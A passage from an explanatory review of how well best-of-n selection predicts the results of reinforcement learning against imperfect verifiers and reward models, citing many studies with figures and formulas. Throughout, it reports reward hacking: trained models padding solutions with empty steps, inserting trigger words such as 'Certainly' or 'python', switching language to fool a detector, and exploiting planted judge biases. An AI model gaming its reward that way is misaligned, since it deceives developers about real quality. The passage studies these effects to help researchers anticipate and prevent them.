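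The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000. But they fitted a and b separately for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, and no formula converts one pair into the other, so a developer with a complete best-of-n curve would still not have the curve for training.

KL divergence was also a poor common scale. At the same divergence, training had achieved less than selection and had also done less damage. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the divergence but not to the score. The methods looked much more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted true reward against proxy reward. Training at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gain in true reward, but it went on to reach a higher peak. A best-of-n curve is therefore best used to look up the true reward at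 the proxy reward that training has reached. This takes more compute as training continues, because each further rise in proxy reward multiplies the number of samples needed.

All of these results use one reward model in place of human judges. If the small reward models share some of its mistakes, the true curves for human judgement could be worse.

### What later work has added

The training curve seems to apply beyond PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods like DPO, which need no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

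Aouad and colleagues revisited the question with newer models and varied the amount of data used to train the verifier. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and the team trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Qwen3-4B wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 requests. The team either picked the best of n answers or reweighted the same answers by exp(r/β), as ideal training would. With both methods, the highest true reward rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this law fit the two almost equally well. Under this law, a developer has to square the number of comparisons to raise the attainable gain by about 41%.

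This result supports the theory that selection and ideal training agree on answers the fixed model can produce. It is not evidence about real training, because no model was trained and reweighting can't introduce an answer that isn't among the 8,192 samples.

Studies of reinforcement learning with reliable verifiers suggest that the importance of answers outside the fixed model's samples varies by task. Yue and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to mathematics problems from the original and trained models and counted only the best answer from each. The trained model's lead disappeared at between 100 and 1,000 samples. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same comparison for programs that produce graphics and estimates, by extrapolating from fitted lines, that the lead would last until between a million and 100 million samples. A few hundred samples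 from the fixed model may therefore contain most of what training will bring out in mathematics, but they would miss much of it in graphics.

Training can make a model worse at best-of-n. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports lower quality at large n after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and proposes training the model to improve the best of several answers rather than each answer separately. Quality probably declines because the trained model's answers have become more alike, so extra samples add less.

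### Few samples and many

Best-of-n mostly measures how well a verifier ranks ordinary answers when n is small, but only the top of the ranking matters when n is large. Suppose two verifiers score 99% of a model's answers identically and differ only in the 1% they score highest, with one giving its top scores to correct answers and the other to wrong ones. Best-of-n returns an answer from the top 1% whenever at least one sample falls there, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The two verifiers' accuracies therefore differ by 2 percentage points at n = 2, by 15 at n = 16 and by more than 99 at n = 500. A test with two or four samples could easily miss the difference. No amount of extra data at small n would reliably fix this, because verifiers with nearly the same results at small n can have very different results at large n.

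Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show how large the reversal can be in practice. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions from three benchmarks and used a public reward model to pick the best of up to 512 answers to each question. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On the difficult BigBench-Hard tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

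Their remedy lowers the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and its predictions are less accurate for answers unlike those. Subtracting this prediction error from the reward raised the GSM8K peak to 82.6% and left accuracy at 81.1% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked better, with 22.1% at 512 samples. The decline seems to come largely from unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly.

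A developer can run such a sweep before training, and one pool of 512 answers per request is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n. If accuracy starts to fall during the sweep, the developer has good reason to expect trouble in training. If accuracy is still rising at n = 512, the result covers only the first 5.2 nats, and only in directions the original model already explores.

### Which reward model is best to train on?

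Best-of-n is also a way to compare reward models with little compute. The largest direct check is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark where most tasks require a reward model to find the one good answer among four. The paper also tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87, so benchmark accuracy is a very good guide to how well a reward model picks answers.

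Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Across all 17, the published best-of-16 and training results have a correlation of about 0.85, which looks just as good. But it depends on three reward models that they deliberately spoiled by training them on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.54. The table shows why. Its two columns average different tasks, so scores should only be compared within a column. Before training, Tulu scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

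| Reward models | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu's own lineage, trained on similar requests | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from Tulu's lineage, trained on different requests | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

A developer who chose a reward model by its best-of-16 score would have taken the one that scored 56.4. Training on it raised Tulu from 54.1 to 54.5, while training on any of the nine in the first row would have raised it to about 60. Best-of-16 did not usefully rank those nine either. The one with the lowest best-of-16 score came fourth in training, and all nine finished within 1.2 points of each other.

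Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the model in training should share a lineage. A shared base model isn't enough, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu have the same one and differ only in their later training. The cause is less clear. The Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting among Tulu's original answers, so poor judgement of those answers can't be the explanation. They may score less accurately on the new kinds of answers that Tulu produces as it changes. Their scores may also have suited the training settings less well, although the gap remained with a weaker KL penalty.

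Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the team used DPO to train a copy of Llama to prefer the top-scoring answer to a lower-ranked one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, against 1178 for untrained Llama. Four of the nine rated slightly below untrained Llama, though within the margin of error. The size of the reward model did not predict the rating. The copy trained with the largest, at 340 billion parameters, came last, and the copy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model rated 31 points above the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

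The team looked for measurements on fixed answers that would have predicted this ranking, and published the collection as Preference Proxy Evaluations. Accuracy at guessing which of two answers a person had preferred predicted the ranking best. Measures of the answer picked in best-of-32 predicted it less well. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average performance, possibly because training can exploit any area where the scores are unreliable. Of these reward models, the ones that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models.

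Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final ratings, but they tested only nine reward models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared 12 metrics in 12 domains on the same nine models, so the best metric's success may be partly luck. Their DPO training used a fixed set of answers from the original model, so it resembles selection more than reinforcement learning does. They warn that PPO might need different qualities in a reward model.

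### The spread of the scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while most training also uses their size. Razin and colleagues (2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, showed that training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives to one model's answers to the same request.

The formula for ideal training shows how this can happen. Suppose half of a model's programs are good. One verifier scores good programs 1 and bad ones 0, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both score every good program above every bad one, so best-of-n returns the same program with either. With β = 0.1, training on the first verifier's scores multiplies the odds of a good program by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so nearly every program the model writes is good. Training on the second's multiplies the odds by e⁰·¹, or 1.11, and the share of good programs rises only from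 50% to 52.5%. To get the same result with the second verifier, the developer would have to reduce β a hundredfold.

The training method can remove some of this difference. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so both verifiers in the example would produce the same advantages. But the division amplifies random noise as well as real differences. A developer can measure the spread before training by scoring several answers to each request. The result applies only to that verifier and model together, because a verifier that separates one model's answers well may give nearly the same score to all of another's.

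### When extra steps earn extra reward

Some rewards fail in training because of how developers add them up. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested two types of reward model known to help select better solutions to math problems. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model scores every step. The team used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for matching the known answer, to which they added the reward from one of the two models.

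Training with the known answers alone raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from the untrained model's 24.90% to 30.58%. Adding the outcome reward model made no difference (30.57%), presumably because an estimate of correctness adds nothing when training already has the correct answer. The outcome reward model might still be useful where developers have no answers to check against. Adding the process reward model reduced accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the data, and later passes reduced it further.

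The model had learned to write needless steps. Each step received a positive score and training summed the scores, so longer solutions scored higher. Five sound steps at 0.9 each total 4.5, and fifty empty ones at 0.2 each add another 10. In one case the model continued past the end of its solution with one-word steps, bringing its total score to 146.42.

Picking the best of a fixed model's answers would hardly have revealed this flaw, because the model rarely wrote such solutions before training. Gao, Xu and colleagues confirmed the flaw without further training by adding meaningless or repeated steps to correct solutions, which raised the total reward. This check takes little compute, but a developer has to guess first which kind of padding will raise the reward.

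Two changes repaired the reward. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from every step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a sound step scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and an empty step scored 0.2 gets −0.3, so padding no longer raises the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. These differences add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. With both changes, accuracy reached 31.44%, slightly better than with the known answers alone. The process reward model judged individual steps the same way as in the run that collapsed to 11.16%.

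Step-by-step rewards can also fail when longer solutions don't automatically earn more. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward from expert solutions and averaged it over a solution's length. Using this reward to pick the best of 16 answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4 points. They also trained models on the reward with GRPO, updating it as the models changed. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% when the reward scored only the end of each solution, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token, and 38.4% when it scored every token. Imitating the expert solutions gave 70.1%.

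## Why do a verifier's errors act differently in training than in selection?

Best-of-n uses a verifier to choose among answers from a fixed model. If 10% of the model's answers are wrong but the verifier accepts them, that share is still 10% after a million selections. In training, the share can grow because rewarding an answer makes similar answers more likely. Whether it grows depends less on the verifier's error rate than on what its errors have in common.

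### Two error rates

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose a model writes functions to compute a median, and half of them are right. A verifier with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% accepts 45 right functions and 10 wrong ones out of 100. The accuracy of best-of-n therefore approaches 45/55, or 82%, as n grows.

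Suppose a model learns to imitate the accepted programs perfectly, and developers repeat the process with the trained model. If the verifier's errors are random and independent, a wrong program that passed in one round will probably fail in the next. Each round multiplies the odds of a right program by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so accuracy rises from 50% to 82%, the limit for a single round of selection, and then to 95% and 99%.

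If the errors are systematic, the verifier accepts the same wrong programs every time, such as those that fail only on empty lists. In this idealized process, the model writes only programs the verifier accepts after one round, so further rounds leave accuracy at 82%. Real training can end with much lower accuracy, because the reward doesn't favour right programs over accepted wrong ones, and the wrong ones may be easier to write.

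### What random errors do to the signal

With random errors, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. In the example it is 0.7. With σ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards, GRPO gives right answers an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. Here σ is about 0.50 and the gap is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. Random errors leave the direction of learning unchanged and weaken the push.

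In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model of GRPO and conclude that any positive J eventually leads to full accuracy, while a negative J leads to collapse. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

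| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction. But each run lasted only two passes through the data, so the experiment can't confirm that the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

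The two verifiers with J = 0.3 would give very different results in selection. The one with no false positives accepts only correct programs, so best-of-n would solve every problem for which the verifier accepts at least one sample. Most programs the other accepts are wrong, and best-of-n would level off at 17% or less. But the models trained with these two verifiers ended up 1.4 points apart.

The formula J/σ may explain why false positives do more harm than false negatives even in training. When most answers are wrong, accepting 70% of them adds far more noise to the rewards than rejecting 70% of the few right ones. At the model's starting accuracy, σ is about 0.44 with false positives and 0.19 with false negatives, so the initial signal is 2.3 times stronger with false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the speed of learning late in training, but by their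 own formulas, learning at that stage is slower with false negatives.

Gupta and Joshi describe several limits to the result. One is that a KL penalty stops the model before it reaches full accuracy, at a point that depends on J. In the earlier formula for ideal training, random verifier errors change the factor that multiplies the odds of a right answer from exp(1/β) to exp(J/β). With β = 0.5, a model that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 88% with a perfect verifier and 80% with one that has J = 0.7, however long training lasts.

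Tolerance for reward errors also varies between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In other experiments, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, though an unusual training setup may have caused some of that loss. The derivation also assumes that a verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right, but for most real verifiers it also depends on what the answer looks like.

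### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by introducing them into a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo 3 7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO and tracked the true reward throughout. Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems, respectively.

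| Planted error | Qwen, % solved | OLMo, % solved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
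| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends near the level of clean training. OLMo's 80.0% with random rejections only loosely fits this pattern. In a plateau, the true reward rises but levels off below the level of clean training, and in a collapse it falls. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned a full reward, so the groups no longer provided a learning signal.

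The two keywords had such different effects because each led the models to approach the problem differently. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word first and then mostly did the sum correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something like a program and made up its output. Those responses earned the full reward, so nothing in training preserved the models' arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t, the feature that makes the verifier accept an answer:

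C(t) = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y)

where S is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, |S| is their number, and A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose half of a group's programs are right, so right ones have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If three right programs and one wrong one contain the trigger, C = (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average.

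About 60 training runs tested whether this number predicts the outcome. In each run, the verifier accepted any answer containing a three-word phrase that the untrained model already used in 5 to 15% of its answers. Four cases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
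| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. Rarer phrases with a negative one usually did no harm, because correct answers without them also earned the reward and replaced them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau. These are tendencies across many runs, but a phrase's frequency and its conditional advantage both come from the untrained model's answers. A fixed model's answers can therefore contain the information needed to predict the kind of failure, provided the developer knows the trigger and has the right answers.

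The prediction holds only for the model it comes from. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that verifier's false positive rate stayed at zero and training went as it would with a perfect verifier. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the same model usually collapsed instead of reaching a plateau.

### A stricter verifier with a worse result

One comparison in this experiment reverses the ranking of two verifiers. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepts near misses on both sides of the right answer, so that it accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. The new verifier accepts every right answer and fewer wrong ones, so it starts with a lower FPR.

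In best-of-n, the stricter verifier can't do worse. If the samples include a right answer, both verifiers accept it, and the stricter one accepts fewer wrong answers that could be picked instead. If no sample is right, both fail. A developer who compared the two on a fixed model would choose the stricter one for any n.

In training, the verifier with errors on only one side of the right answer gave the worse result, especially with OLMo. Those errors reward a model for consistently guessing too high or too low, which pulls it away from the right answer, while errors on both sides reward it for staying close.

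J can also underestimate how much a model will learn. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its FNR was close to 100% at the start and J was close to zero. The models still learned arithmetic after a delay, although the rule for random errors predicted almost no learning. The FNR fell quickly because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

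Longer training doesn't reliably repair these errors, but correct rewards can. With the perfect verifier on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the models mostly kept producing the trigger alongside their correct reasoning.

All of this evidence comes from one arithmetic task with artificial verifier errors. The pattern held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Real verifiers have many flaws at once, and a model may never find the dangerous ones.

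### Errors in real verifiers

Some natural errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on ordinary unit tests with training on stricter ones. The ordinary tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, and 8.8% of the answers they rewarded were false positives. Nearly half of these were actually wrong programs, and the rest included usable code that the stricter tests rejected by mistake. But the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was practically the same with either set of tests. Training rewarded wrong programs that the model would have written anyway, but didn't teach it to write more of them.

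Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a more harmful case in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They began with rule-based verifiers, which use hand-written rules to compare a final answer with the known one. When these verifiers accept an answer, they are right more than 99% of the time, but they reject about 14% of right answers, often because the answer is written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The team therefore had a small language model recheck each rejected answer.

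On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify answers raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 68% to 73%. It also raised recall (the share of right answers that the model accepts) from 49% to 62%.

The fine-tuned verifier did worse than the ordinary model when used in training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks after training with the rules alone and 57.3% when the ordinary model gave second opinions. With the fine-tuned verifier, the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the reward from this verifier rose sharply, while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o on 1,000 training questions per checkpoint, diverged from it and then fell steeply. The Qwen model had learned to produce certain answers that the verifier accepted even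 though they had no mathematical content.

The fixed answers came from a stronger model that was trying to solve the problems, so they revealed little about how the verifier would handle empty answers. Huang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the ordinary model, yet the training run that used it stayed healthy. They suspect that the Qwen model wasn't capable enough to find those weaknesses.

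Higher accuracy did not by itself cause the collapse. A 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without written reasoning had a precision of 90% and a recall of 78%, better than either of the smaller ones. In training, its reward stayed within half a percentage point of the true reward. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to sway the verdict. The process reward model that rewarded needless steps also judged ordinary solutions well.

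If the verifier depends on the model being trained, its error rates can rise even faster. Majority voting, which raised accuracy in all of the earlier tests on fixed models, can also serve as a verifier by rewarding each answer that matches the most common one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained this way came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Because its answers almost always agreed, the training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A fixed model's vote can only miss answers, but in training a popular wrong answer becomes more popular with each step. Gupta and Joshi note that such training can work well on small sets of problems but tends to collapse in longer runs on large ones.

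### Where accuracy chose the better verifier

Accuracy on fixed answers has also ranked verifiers correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for a good response), and the verifier decided which criteria a response met. A panel of three stronger models served as the reference.

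They first tested candidate verifiers on the untrained Qwen model's responses. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen with each verifier in each subject.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the better verifier to train on. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Among the criteria that a verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the copy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The copy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving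 at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

This test was more likely to produce a correct ranking than Huang and colleagues' experiment because the fixed answers came from the same model that was later trained, and the verifiers were 9 to 16 points apart in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite another study with a similar gap, in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a model and judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse. Neither result shows that accuracy can distinguish between verifiers of similar quality. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one copy per verifier and subject, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

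Their test correctly predicted which reviewer is best to train on, but not whether training helps overall. When the panel's models compared medical responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of questions, even though the trained copy had learned from the better verifier. The trained copy's responses were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults. A verifier that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward a model for adding material.

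Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a rubric judge so that it gave a bonus to responses with a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In those six, exploitation tended to begin sooner if the feature had appeared more often in successful responses during the first 60 steps. This resembles the finding that rare triggers spread when they have a positive conditional advantage. The same type of bias, a preference for certain words, took hold at step 116 in instruction-following but at step 460 in medicine.

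### Gains from random rewards

So far, training has mostly done worse than the verifier's accuracy suggested, but it can also do much better. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The first version of the paper also reports a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

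Best-of-n with a random verifier (J = 0) returns a random sample, so selection would gain nothing. Selecting for incorrect answers would lower accuracy. A developer who relied on best-of-n would have rejected both rewards and been wrong about the result of training, at least for this model. Training on similar rewards often produced no gain with Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards may therefore strengthen what the model already does most. This Qwen model already reasoned in program code, without running it, in 65% of its answers, and that share rose to over 90%. Reasoning this way tends to help it with mathematics.

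Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, although it does make answers more uniform. They also find gains from random rewards in models from other families. They argue that when a model is usually right, random rewards reinforce few wrong answers, so they do less damage and the model is more likely to improve. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports significant gains with clipping switched off, but it rewarded answers for their format and length rather than at random.

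Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, whereas a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment on newly generated calculations, where only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted ones caused a rapid collapse, as one would predict from J.

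Memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of an OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, when the model had begun to train on more specialized data. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. Since the feedback was identical, the difference must come from the models.

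The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step. One checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. They conclude that training can bring out abilities a model has but rarely uses, even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

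The highest figures are the best of 16 or 32 runs, so they overstate the typical gain. In one set of runs, the best rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer needs correct answers to find the best run, so random rewards alone would not reliably deliver such a gain.

Something similar happens with rewards in a prompt. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a fixed Qwen model revised its answers after seeing messages about their reward. False messages helped less than real ones but still raised accuracy above the baseline. On hard questions, messages that marked an answer wrong were often correct by chance, and they led the model to reconsider.

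The reported starting accuracy may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardized results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. If the original model did badly only because of the prompt, part of the gain from training may come from learning to cope with that prompt.

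A gain from training, like an in-context gain, therefore has to be compared with what the model would have achieved without useful feedback. Gupta and Joshi recommend an extra training run with random rewards, along with tests on more than one family of models and on problems newer than the models. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, a difference of only 7.7 points. A forecast based on the verifier's accuracy can predict at most those 7.7 points, since the rest didn't depend on the verifier.

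## Which measurements taken before training do predict how it ends?

A verifier's accuracy on fixed answers doesn't show whether its mistakes reward a behaviour the model could learn, or how often its scores will differ enough for the model to learn from them. Arunkumar and colleagues measured both for a range of faulty verifiers and compared these measurements with the harm each verifier did in training. Other researchers have looked for warning signs in the original model's answers or in earlier training runs. Any forecast from a fixed model also assumes that the model responds to feedback the same way whether or not it classifies the situation as training.

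### An audit with an exact judge

Arunkumar and colleagues chose access-control policies because a program can compute the true reward of any explanation of a policy's decision. A policy is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out every decision and then find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that is enough to determine the decision whatever the other features are, but is no longer enough if any feature is removed from the set.

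A second program lists the features that an explanation cites. Precision is the share of those features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward combines them, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The padded explanation described earlier cited eight features, but only three determined the result. Its precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.75/1.375, or about 0.55, but the faulty verifier gave it 1.00.

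That verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so padding carried no penalty. Each of the other faulty verifiers also corrupted one part of the exact calculation. One checked only the decision, and another measured recall but not precision. A third randomly misread which features an explanation cited, a fourth treated related features as interchangeable, and a fifth used an outdated policy with a rule missing. The last used a language model, Claude Haiku, to list the cited features.

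To audit these verifiers, the team used templates to write explanations for 60 requests, so they knew which features each explanation cited. Some gave a full minimal reason, some gave half of one, and some cited everything. Others cited only irrelevant features, gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision. The audit measures the selection error over pairs of explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as half an error. It also measures the signed gap, which is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

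The two numbers can distinguish verifiers that look equally accurate. On the policies used in training, selection error was 0.209 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.192 for the verifier that misread 15% of features. But the sufficiency verifier was optimistic, with a gap of +0.185, while the other was pessimistic, with a gap of −0.060.

### From the audit to the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true reward reached by training with the exact verifier minus the true reward reached with the faulty one. Across 13 runs with faulty verifiers, they fitted the relation

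damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps with a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The product makes sense because s reflects how often the verifier ranks answers wrongly, and u reflects how often its rankings reach the model at all.

Each training step used one group of eight explanations. For a verifier that passes each answer with probability p, the share of groups with unequal scores, and hence a learning signal, is

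1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If each answer passes with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.95 and only 8% when p is 0.99. A developer can estimate the starting value of p by scoring groups of the original model's answers. A short pilot run gives a better estimate of p during training, because p changes as the model learns.

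In the padding run described earlier, the sufficiency verifier's proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. Of the 150 steps, 82 had a learning signal, so u was 0.547. The relation gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207. The two runs with the exact verifier averaged 0.871, so the actual damage was 0.871 − 0.667 = 0.204. The table shows this run and six others.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with a signal | Fitted damage | Actual damage |
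|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55% | 0.207 | 0.204 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.148 | 0.193 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.270 | 0.230 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89% | 0.045 | −0.003 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.057 | 0.006 |

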